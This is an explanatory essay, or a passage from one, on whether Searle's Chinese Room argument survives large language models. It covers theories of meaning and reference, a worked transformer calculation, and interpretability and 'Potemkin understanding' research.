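Piantadosi and Hill reject the premise that meaning has to connect words with something outside language. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" and can reason about a king of San Francisco, though neither exists. Even a word for an ordinary object may not get its meaning from the objects it refers to. Postage stamps are usually small pieces of paper, but a country could make them of glass, and intelligent ants might use chemical traces. A stamp is roughly something that people pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on its relations to "payment", "letter" and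 "delivery".

Like Rapaport's theory, this is a version of conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill think that a model can learn much of a word's conceptual role from text, because people's concepts shaped the text. They compare this to working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. In their view, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like. Similarly, people knew something about what "water" meant before anyone discovered that water is H<sub>2</sub>O.

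Researchers can use color to test how much a model can learn from text. Red is more similar to orange than to green, and a model that has never seen a color might pick up such relations from the way people use the words. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Patel and Pavlick tested this in 2022 with several language models, including GPT-3. They showed each model some color terms with their RGB codes, which describe a color by its amounts of red, green and blue (red is 255, 0, 0). They then asked for the codes of other color terms, and GPT-3 did well.

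Web pages contain many color codes, so GPT-3 might have memorized some of them. Memorization is a harder explanation to defend for a second experiment, in which Patel and Pavlick built small grids out of text characters. The position of one special character in each grid showed the meaning of a word such as "left" or "northeast". After being given examples of only some directions, GPT-3, unlike smaller models, could apply others in new grids, even when the researchers rotated the whole arrangement.

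These models still needed a few examples that connected words to codes or grids. In a broader 2023 study, Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models and found that the two groups organized their representations in similar ways. This finding bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a model learns from English text and a large pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. They thought it would be ridiculous to ask this model how many dogs in a picture are jumping. But if text and pictures have enough structure in common, a system might be able to match them. Programs have already matched words across two languages this way, without a dictionary.

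Similar structure may still not be enough for reference. On a perfectly even color circle, one could move every color word a third of the way around without changing the relations among the words. Real color space is less even, which rules out some of these shifts, but the hamburger rulebook that also fits a railway line raises the same difficulty. *The Vector Grounding Problem* argues that many networks of representations could be equally coherent, so something outside the network has to connect it with the actual world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) likewise holds that even a theory that explains meaning by inferences needs some interaction with the world. Piantadosi and Hill could answer that meaning doesn't always require reference, which they treat as one optional part of a concept's role. Their view then explains what a model may know about "stamp" better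 than it explains how the model's word comes to refer to any particular stamp.

On this view, whether the operator's answers mean something depends on how the states of the system relate to one another, not on whether he knows Chinese. The four-rule rulebook contains too few relations to give 吃 much meaning, while a rulebook for fluent conversation would probably contain enough. But good answers don't guarantee that these relations exist, because Block's table of stored conversations would produce the same answers without relating hamburgers to hunger or payment. Piantadosi and Hill would therefore have to look inside the room to tell whether its answers meant anything.

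### Words with a history

A different reply accepts that reference matters but denies that a speaker needs any experience of what a word refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, imagine Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. It says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete, but it was Kurt Gödel who proved this. Luke has never met Peano, and his only substantive belief about him is true of Gödel instead. Yet when Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" must refer to Peano.

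Luke's word refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, their trail would have no such history and would not refer to anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may resemble Luke. Its training data consist of words that people have used to refer to things, and this history may be enough for the model's own words to refer, even if the model has no access to it. They therefore reject the argument that models' words cannot refer because models receive only form and form cannot determine reference.

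For them, the question is whether a model belongs to a linguistic community in the relevant sense, and they don't claim to have a decisive answer. They also leave open whether the model itself refers to anything with its words. Bender and Koller could accept the whole argument and still maintain that a model cannot *learn* which things its words refer to.

If history is enough, even the miniature rulebook produces meaningful answers. When the operator hands out 没吃, he has copied characters that Chinese speakers have long used to talk about eating, so they can mean "he did not eat" even though he doesn't understand them. History also rules out the railway reading, which the relations among the characters could not do. But this helps strong AI very little, because a parrot might repeat a name with the right history, and that history would not help it understand whose name it was.

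### States that track the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière focus more on a model's internal states than on the words it produces. They point out that researchers use "grounding" for five kinds of connection: between a representation and the world, sensory and motor representations, other words, a shared understanding between speakers, or a store of facts. They argue that only a connection to the world can explain how a system escapes from Harnad's dictionary, because the other four connect representations to more representations.

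Their view conflicts with Harnad's. In *Language Writ Large*, he admits he is surprised by how much ChatGPT can do, but thinks it lacks a sensorimotor connection between its words and the things they refer to. A text-only model combines names, as in the third stage of his proposal, without going through the first two, which depend on the senses.

Mollo and Millière answer with a thought experiment. Scientists fit millions of newborns with an implant that records everything they see, hear and do throughout their lives. A neural network then learns to predict the next few seconds of these recordings. It would form a very rich sensorimotor connection between the word "hamburger", the sight of a hamburger and the movements of picking one up. But it would have learned only from recordings of other people's contact with the world, just as a language model learns only from their writing. This is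 a good reason to deny that sensory data are enough for reference. It is less effective against Harnad's Total Turing Test, which requires a robot that can interact with actual hamburgers.

Mollo and Millière hold that an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through selection or learning. This view follows the causal theories that also support the robot reply. They think some language models meet the condition, particularly those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this training, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the answers that people prefer.

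The common but false belief that people use only ten percent of their brains shows why human feedback might matter. A model rewarded only for predicting text should repeat the claim wherever a web page would, but people who rate answers for accuracy will mark it down. A state that helps the model distinguish true claims about brains from popular false ones may therefore survive training because it tracks the facts. If that state later leads the model to give a false answer, it has failed to do what it was supposed to do, and so can count as misrepresenting the facts.

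One difficulty is that raters reward what they believe, so the state might track what people find convincing. This resembles the problem of whether a robot's symbol means "hamburger" or "hamburger or bagel". In *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, Schüle (2024) objects that feedback mainly controls a model's output and leaves its internal representations much as they were, since earlier GPT models had similar semantic abilities without it. If so, feedback may add too little to explain how the model's states came to refer. Bender and Koller could also accept much of the argument, because ratings from people who know about the world provide information beyond the text.

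The history of the rulebook would matter in the same way. Suppose the people outside the room report every false answer, and the programmers keep revising the rules until the answers fit the facts. A mark the operator makes on his scratch paper might then refer to something because the programmers kept the rule for making it, since it helped produce true answers. The operator wouldn't need to know this. If someone replaced the rulebook with an identical one that had come about by accident, the same mark would refer to nothing.

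Mollo and Millière say they are not arguing that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what reference would achieve without understanding. Such reference would at least count against Searle's claim that a computer's states are about things only because people interpret them. A system could then have original intentionality without understanding, which Searle came to regard as impossible after he tied intentionality to consciousness.

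### Bats, cuckoos and intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right intentions, and that language models lack those intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying animal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If they are right, "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though nobody else took it that way.

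They think the point applies to all words. A string of sounds could belong to endlessly many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to connect it to the conventions of one of them. They don't require speakers to think about conventions, because that requirement would exclude small children. Sita has the necessary intention if her concept of the animal explains why she used the word.

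Their case against language models begins with the point that a model gives the token for "bat" the same list of numbers whether it stands for an animal or for equipment. But this describes only the first step in processing text. As Schüle explains, current models then represent a word differently in different contexts, such as "play" in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". A model could therefore have different internal states for the two kinds of bat, and one of them could explain why it wrote "bat".

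Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a set of vectors, the lists of numbers inside the model, could have endlessly many interpretations. The same is true of the firing of Sita's neurons, unless something such as their causal history determines what they represent. If history can determine what neurons represent, they need a reason why it can't do the same for a model's vectors. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that training teaches a model only to predict tokens. This is a serious reason to doubt that the model has beliefs about bats, but a system trained for one purpose can acquire other abilities.

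A better reply to Mandelkern and Linzen draws on Saul Kripke, the philosopher whose work inspired the historical account of names. Kripke thought that borrowing a name required intending to use it as other people did. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer talking about the emperor. So history may not be enough, and a model would also need some state that served the same function as this intention. Mandelkern and Linzen suggest that the intention could be so undemanding that many speakers could not describe it.

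The operator does not intend to say anything in Chinese. Suppose he hands out a slip that reads 窗外有杜鹃, which can mean that there is a cuckoo or an azalea outside the window. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that a reader who thinks of a cuckoo gives the slip an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. But if someone asks where it is now and the room answers that it has flown away, the first answer was more likely about a bird. The second answer tells the reader something about how the room keeps track of its conversation, whereas an ant trail cannot answer follow-up questions.

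Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, also argues that a model's output gets its meaning from the people who read it. In his view, words mean something only within a practice in which people can challenge one another and hold one another responsible. He argues that a model can't take part in this practice, however capable it becomes, but leaves open whether future institutions could allow a machine to do so. On this account, the operator's slip of paper becomes an answer when a Chinese reader accepts it as one. This explains why nobody would hold the room responsible for a lie, but being answerable for one's words seems different from referring to things with them. For example, a witness's words still refer to the people she names even if a court refuses to hear her.

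Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a concession that separates the room from a language model. They accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* has meaning, because Rachel Carson meant something by the words and the photocopier preserves that meaning. The operator's 没吃 could likewise mean "he did not eat" if the programmers intended that meaning when they wrote the rule that produces it. This is less plausible for answers the programmers didn't foresee. No programmer wrote a language model's rules with particular answers in mind, and the people who wrote its training text used different sentences to mean different things.

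## Whether large language models make the room more or less convincing

A language model's weights, with instructions for using them, could now replace the rulebook that Searle had to imagine. The operator would still learn no Chinese, but his work would be quite different from matching one batch of characters to another. Researchers have also begun to find out what such a rulebook contains.

### A language model worked by hand

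Current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, explain how a transformer turns text into a prediction. By hand, the work would go like this:

1. The operator divides the Chinese text into tokens and finds each token's number in a long list. In Keller and Eisenmann's English example, "unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness", with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291.
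2. He looks up each token's number in a table and copies out the list of numbers next to it. In a model the size of GPT-2, each list has 768 numbers. Larger models use thousands.
3. He takes the lists through a series of layers. In each layer, he compares every token's list with the lists for earlier tokens and mixes in numbers from the ones that match best. He then multiplies the results by tables of weights, adds them up and applies a fixed formula. This is how the list for "bat" comes to depend on which kind of bat the text is about.
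4. He uses the final list for the last token to calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities.
5. He picks a token, writes it down, adds it to the text and starts again.

The fourth step is easy to try on a small scale. Suppose that someone has asked whether the angry customer ate, that the vocabulary has only three tokens, and that the operator's final list is just (2, 1). He multiplies each number in this list by the matching weight and adds the results:

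| Token | Weights | Calculation | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 没 | 0.5, 1 | 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 吃 | 1, −1 | 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) | 1 | 24% |
| 付 | −1, 2 | 2 × (−1) + 1 × 2 | 0 | 9% |

To get the probabilities, he raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. If he picks the most likely token, he writes 没, then repeats the whole procedure to choose the next token.

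A real model would keep the operator busy for much longer. Each weight takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. Many recent models use only some of their weights for any one token. If a model uses 49 billion, each token takes about 98 billion operations, or roughly 3,100 years at one operation a second. Llama-3.3, whose weights anyone can download, uses all 70 billion of its weights and would take about 4,400 years per token. The operator also has to process the text he receives. If the story and question came to 50 tokens, he would spend about 155,000 years on the first of these models before he could write down any of the answer.

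Producing a single token would take 78 operators in succession, each working day and night for forty years. None of them would produce a whole token alone, so their reports that they had learned no Chinese would be very weak evidence about the conversation. For the operator's testimony to count, Searle would have to imagine one man working at superhuman speed.

### Which differences matter to Searle

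The new rulebook differs from Searle's in at least three ways, and he had grounds for dismissing each of them:

| | Searle's rulebook | A language model | Searle's grounds for ignoring the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Programmers wrote it | Training adjusted the weights until the predictions were good | The same formal steps make up the same program, wherever they came from |
| Contents | Rules for matching shapes | Numbers to multiply and add | Numerals are symbols too, and the operator need not know what they stand for |
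| Readers | The programmers know what the rules are for | Nobody has read it all | What the programmers understand does not help the operator |

(Reading Llama-3.3's weights at one a second would take about 2,200 years.)

Searle's grounds come from his definition of a program. In a 2010 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explained that whether two systems run the same program is "specified independently of any specific physical realization". It also doesn't depend on how anyone came up with the program. Philosophers who think a symbol's history helps determine what it refers to will disagree with him about origins, but he is right about the numbers, because an operator who doesn't know what 吃 means won't learn it by handling 768 decimals instead.

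The fact that nobody has read the rulebook is more awkward for Searle. He held that a computer's states are about things only because programmers or users interpret them that way. This view is natural for Schank's programs, because Schank decided which symbol would stand for eating. But nobody decided what the patterns of numbers inside a language model would stand for. Researchers have to find out, and they can get it wrong. Searle could say that the patterns mean nothing until somebody interprets them, but he would then have to explain why only some interpretations let researchers predict what the model will do.

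### A spider, an ant and the Chinese for "big"

Some early evidence came from the board game Othello. In experiments that began in 2022, researchers trained networks on lists of moves without giving them a board or the rules. A simple program called a probe could then work out from a network's internal numbers which pieces were on which squares. When the researchers changed those numbers to fit a different board position, the network's predicted moves changed too.

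In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced what happened inside Claude when they asked it for the opposite of "small" in several languages. They found that many of the same internal features, including ones for smallness and for opposites, were active in each language.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, tested Anthropic's models by changing their internal states partway through a calculation. They used a tool they call the Jacobian lens. To build it, they measured how small changes to the numbers in one layer affect the numbers in the last layer, and averaged the results over a thousand texts. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens gives a pattern of internal numbers that tends to make the model produce that token, immediately or later.

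One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detected it in the model's middle layers. The researchers then replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the other internal numbers unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

Another of their tests resembled Searle's room in that the question and answer were in Chinese. The researchers asked for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and the model answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers replaced the English words with "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long").

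An operator running this model would notice only that some of his numbers had changed. But if he knew how to use the lens, he could find the English word "big" in his calculations just before he wrote 大, and guess what the character meant. This wouldn't show that running the program had taught him Chinese, because he would have relied on his English and the lens. Still, he would have learned something about the system that he couldn't learn from the four-rule rulebook, which doesn't connect 吃 with any English word.

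Replacing the middle step did not always work. Across 50 questions like the one about the spider, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that fitted the replacement 54 percent of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so 70 percent of the time. The researchers also considered whether the pattern for "ant" might simply contain some of the pattern for "6". If so, replacing the animal and replacing the number should work at the same depth in the network. Replacing the animal took effect about 17 percent earlier, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has. In a sum with two middle steps, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 similarly reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42, then the answer, 49.

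The researchers also checked whether the model could use one pattern for several purposes. After they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. Across 16 kinds of question, such replacements produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Replacements worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens misses some of what happens inside the model, partly because it covers only concepts whose names are single tokens.

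Not everything a model does depends on these patterns. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. According to Anthropic's summary, Claude could still hold a normal conversation when researchers stopped it from using these patterns, but it lost what the company calls higher-order cognitive functions.

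This last result gives Searle some support, because it suggests that fluent speech requires less than reasoning does. A judge who made only small talk might not notice that the patterns were disabled. But the result also counts against the idea that only one uniform kind of symbol-shuffling happens inside.

Most of this evidence comes from the company that makes the models. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an outside author, tries to reproduce a small example on an open model. It concludes that the research does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on this either.

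### Correct definitions and wrong laws

Other researchers have found models that do well on a test of understanding and then fail in ways that a person who passed it would not. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) names this failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements meant to look real from outside.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" begins with why exams work for people. Of the endless possible ways to misunderstand haiku, people fall into only a few. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A few well-chosen questions can therefore show whether a person has understood. The same questions may reveal little about a model if it can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person would.

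The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2 percent of the definitions were correct. They then gave the models three kinds of task that required them to use the concepts they had defined correctly:

| Task | Share wrong | Note |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example of the concept | About 28% | Guessing would give 50%. The researchers double the figure and report 0.55 |
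| Produce an example that meets certain conditions | 40% | |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 40% | |

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but then produced words that did not rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they did not.

These figures would be easier to interpret if Mancoridis and colleagues had given the same tasks to people who could define the concepts. Instead, they argued from examples that such people would not make these mistakes. This is convincing for rhymes, but many economics students can define Pareto optimality and still fail to recognize a case of it.

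The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence about current ones. The study gives mixed evidence about whether training a model to reason at length before it answers helps. DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the seven trained to do this, made the fewest mistakes in recognizing examples but tied for the most in editing them. In a separate test, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same models to classify what they had written. On a scale where 0 means perfect consistency and 1 means guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, DeepSeek-R1 0.04 and another reasoning model, o3-mini, 0.03. By 2025, some models had almost stopped contradicting themselves about their own examples, a failure that does make a model look as if it is handling empty symbols.

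Two members of the same team also studied whether a network that makes good predictions has discovered the law behind them. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton explained their orbits by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it became good at predicting them, even for solar systems it had not seen.

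The researchers then gave the network a small amount of further training to predict the forces on a planet. If it had already found something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. But its predictions were badly wrong, and they implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed with the solar systems the researchers used.

Vafa and colleagues trained networks on many small, invented tasks and looked for patterns in how the networks extended those tasks to new cases. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. A network that relies on the board should treat those sequences alike in every new task, and should usually distinguish them from sequences that lead to other boards. Vafa and colleagues found that their networks relied more on which moves were legal next than on the board.

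This result is compatible with the earlier Othello experiments, because a network can contain information about the whole board and use it to choose moves, but still rely on something simpler when it learns a new task. According to Vafa and colleagues, a probe can show that information is present without showing that the network uses it. Changing the network's internal numbers and seeing its moves change as a result is better evidence of use, though only for the task the network already performs.

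The failure with gravity depended on how the researchers had set up the network. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that it received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens. Before training, the network treated neighboring positions as no more related than distant ones, and it never formed an accurate map of space. Without accurate distances, it was very unlikely to discover a law that depends on them.

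Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead of tokens, added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and limited how many past positions the network received. Given a long stretch of a planet's past positions, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had, but given only the most recent ones, it learned Newton's forces.

Transformers can therefore learn Newton's law of gravity, but good predictions alone do not show that they have. The same is true of people. Kepler predicted orbits without knowing Newton's law, yet nobody would deny that he understood something about the planets. The networks were also small and specialized, so their failure doesn't show that a large language model has no understanding of gravity.

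### The case that the room is more convincing

Searle had to imagine a program that could hold a convincing conversation, but his defenders can now point to real ones. In 1980, a critic could dismiss the thought experiment by saying that no set of formal rules would ever produce a native speaker's conversation. That objection is much harder to defend now that programs without a body or a life story pass for people in some Turing tests.

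Some of the programs' mistakes also look like those of someone who knows how words go together but not what they stand for. Keller and Eisenmann describe a standard psychological test in which a bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", so a person who sees only the label will wrongly expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 could solve this problem. But when the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, the model often failed to account for the person being able to see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that whatever was inside such models was "probably not Theory-of-Mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe.

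Pi and colleagues later found that models solved many of Ullman's altered problems once they were told facts such as that people can see through a clear plastic bag. A person who has looked through one does not need to be told this. Searle's defenders can take the result as a sign of what a system lacks when it has only words. Their opponents can answer that the models could reason about beliefs but had overlooked a fact about bags. Ullman's test also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

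Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and cognitive science at the Santa Fe Institute, said in a 2026 episode of WBUR's *Brainwaves* that what language models do is "very different from what humans do". People predict words too, she said, but a lot more goes on in their brains. Mitchell was not discussing the room, and her view counts more against strong AI's second claim, that the program explains how people understand, than against its first, that the programmed computer itself understands.

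Relying on a model's mistakes is risky for Searle. If its errors are evidence that it does not understand, then a model that stopped making them would give us some evidence that it does, a conclusion Schank could accept but Searle could not.

### The case that the room is less convincing

The writer Robert Wright argues the opposite. In a 2026 conversation with the political scientist Mounk, he said that the side of AI research that centered on "formal rules for manipulating symbols" had lost. Engineers give a language model what Wright calls "gibberish symbols" and train it to predict more of them. But once the model predicts them well, he said, its mathematics contains a representation of what the words mean. Wright also discussed the room in Shapira's *AI Dystopia Is Just 8 Years Away*, an interview whose listed topics include "Killing Searle's Chinese Room".

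Searle meant his argument to cover any program, so the failure of hand-written rules does not refute it. But the picture that made it persuasive does not fit a large language model. Readers found it obvious that a man matching cards by rules understood nothing, and many extended this judgment to the whole room. The same judgment may be true of a language model, but readers cannot reach it by picturing a man with cards.

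Keller and Eisenmann reject the argument that language models cannot understand because a system trained only to predict text can only memorize patterns. They think this argument rests on misconceptions about what optimization can produce, and they want a discussion that neither ignores the differences between people and models nor rules out machine cognition in advance. Wright compares training to natural selection, which also keeps whatever changes work. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, yet it produced brains that can do mathematics. A simple training goal is therefore poor evidence that a model understands nothing, though it isn't evidence of understanding either.

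Choi locates the intelligence in the rulebook. Somebody had to understand Chinese to write it, but it can answer questions that its author never considered. With a language model, the people who understood Chinese were the millions who wrote the training text, none of whom were trying to write a rulebook. Searle could reply that an encyclopedia also contains what its authors knew but understands nothing. The comparison is not quite fair, because an encyclopedia cannot work out an answer that nobody put into it. But Choi defines intelligence by what a system can do, which Searle thought was not enough.

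Research on internal states gives the best reason to find the room less convincing. Supporters of the systems reply could never say much about what in the room did the understanding, apart from the room as a whole. If the operator is running a model like Sonnet 4.5, they can point to a pattern in his calculations that appears when a question is about a spider and helps produce the answer 8, its number of legs. Replacing that pattern with the one for an ant changes the answer to 6. A table of stored conversations would have no such pattern. With the model, "It worked out that the animal was a spider" describes a step that researchers can find and change.

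Searle would say that the researchers have found only more numbers that cause other numbers, and that "spider" is their label. But neuroscientists also have to work out what the firing of brain cells represents. The spider experiment shows only that a state plays part of the right role, so it cannot settle whether playing the whole role is enough for understanding.

Functionalists can also doubt that today's models play enough of the functional role that understanding requires. Slow Boring's *Nobody knows what they’re talking about on A.I. consciousness* (2026) defends a functionalist view and finds "a fairly human-like mind at work" in Claude, but it concludes that existing language models don't quite qualify as conscious, mainly because their memory works so differently from a person's. The essay is about consciousness, but a functionalist could make the same argument about understanding.

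### The argument was about any program

A third view is that none of this affects Searle's argument. He assumed from the start that the room's answers were perfect, so better answers cannot weaken the argument. In a 1999 summary that the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, he wrote that "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have". The same applies to a computer running a language model, since the man could do the model's arithmetic. *From Maps to Metabolism* takes the same approach to robots.

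Even a language model that understood Chinese might not prove Searle wrong. In the same summary, he denied only that a computer could understand Chinese "solely on that basis", meaning solely by running the right program. Suppose a model understood Chinese partly because its training had connected its internal states with the world in the right way. Running the program would then not be enough by itself, so Searle's conclusion would be true, but it would be of little use to someone who wanted to know whether a chatbot understood what they had typed.

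If faultless conversation is no evidence against Searle, then a model's failure to rhyme, or to recognize that people can see into a transparent bag, is no evidence for him. Such failures may show that a particular model does not understand rhyme or transparency, but they can't show that no program ever could.

The view is right about performance, but research on the inside of a model can still be relevant. Searle's argument depends on the judgment that nothing in the room understands Chinese, and people made that judgment with a certain kind of rulebook in mind. Someone who learns that the operator's calculations include a state shared by 大 and "big", and that changing this state predictably changes the answer, can reasonably be less sure of that judgment than a reader was in 1980.
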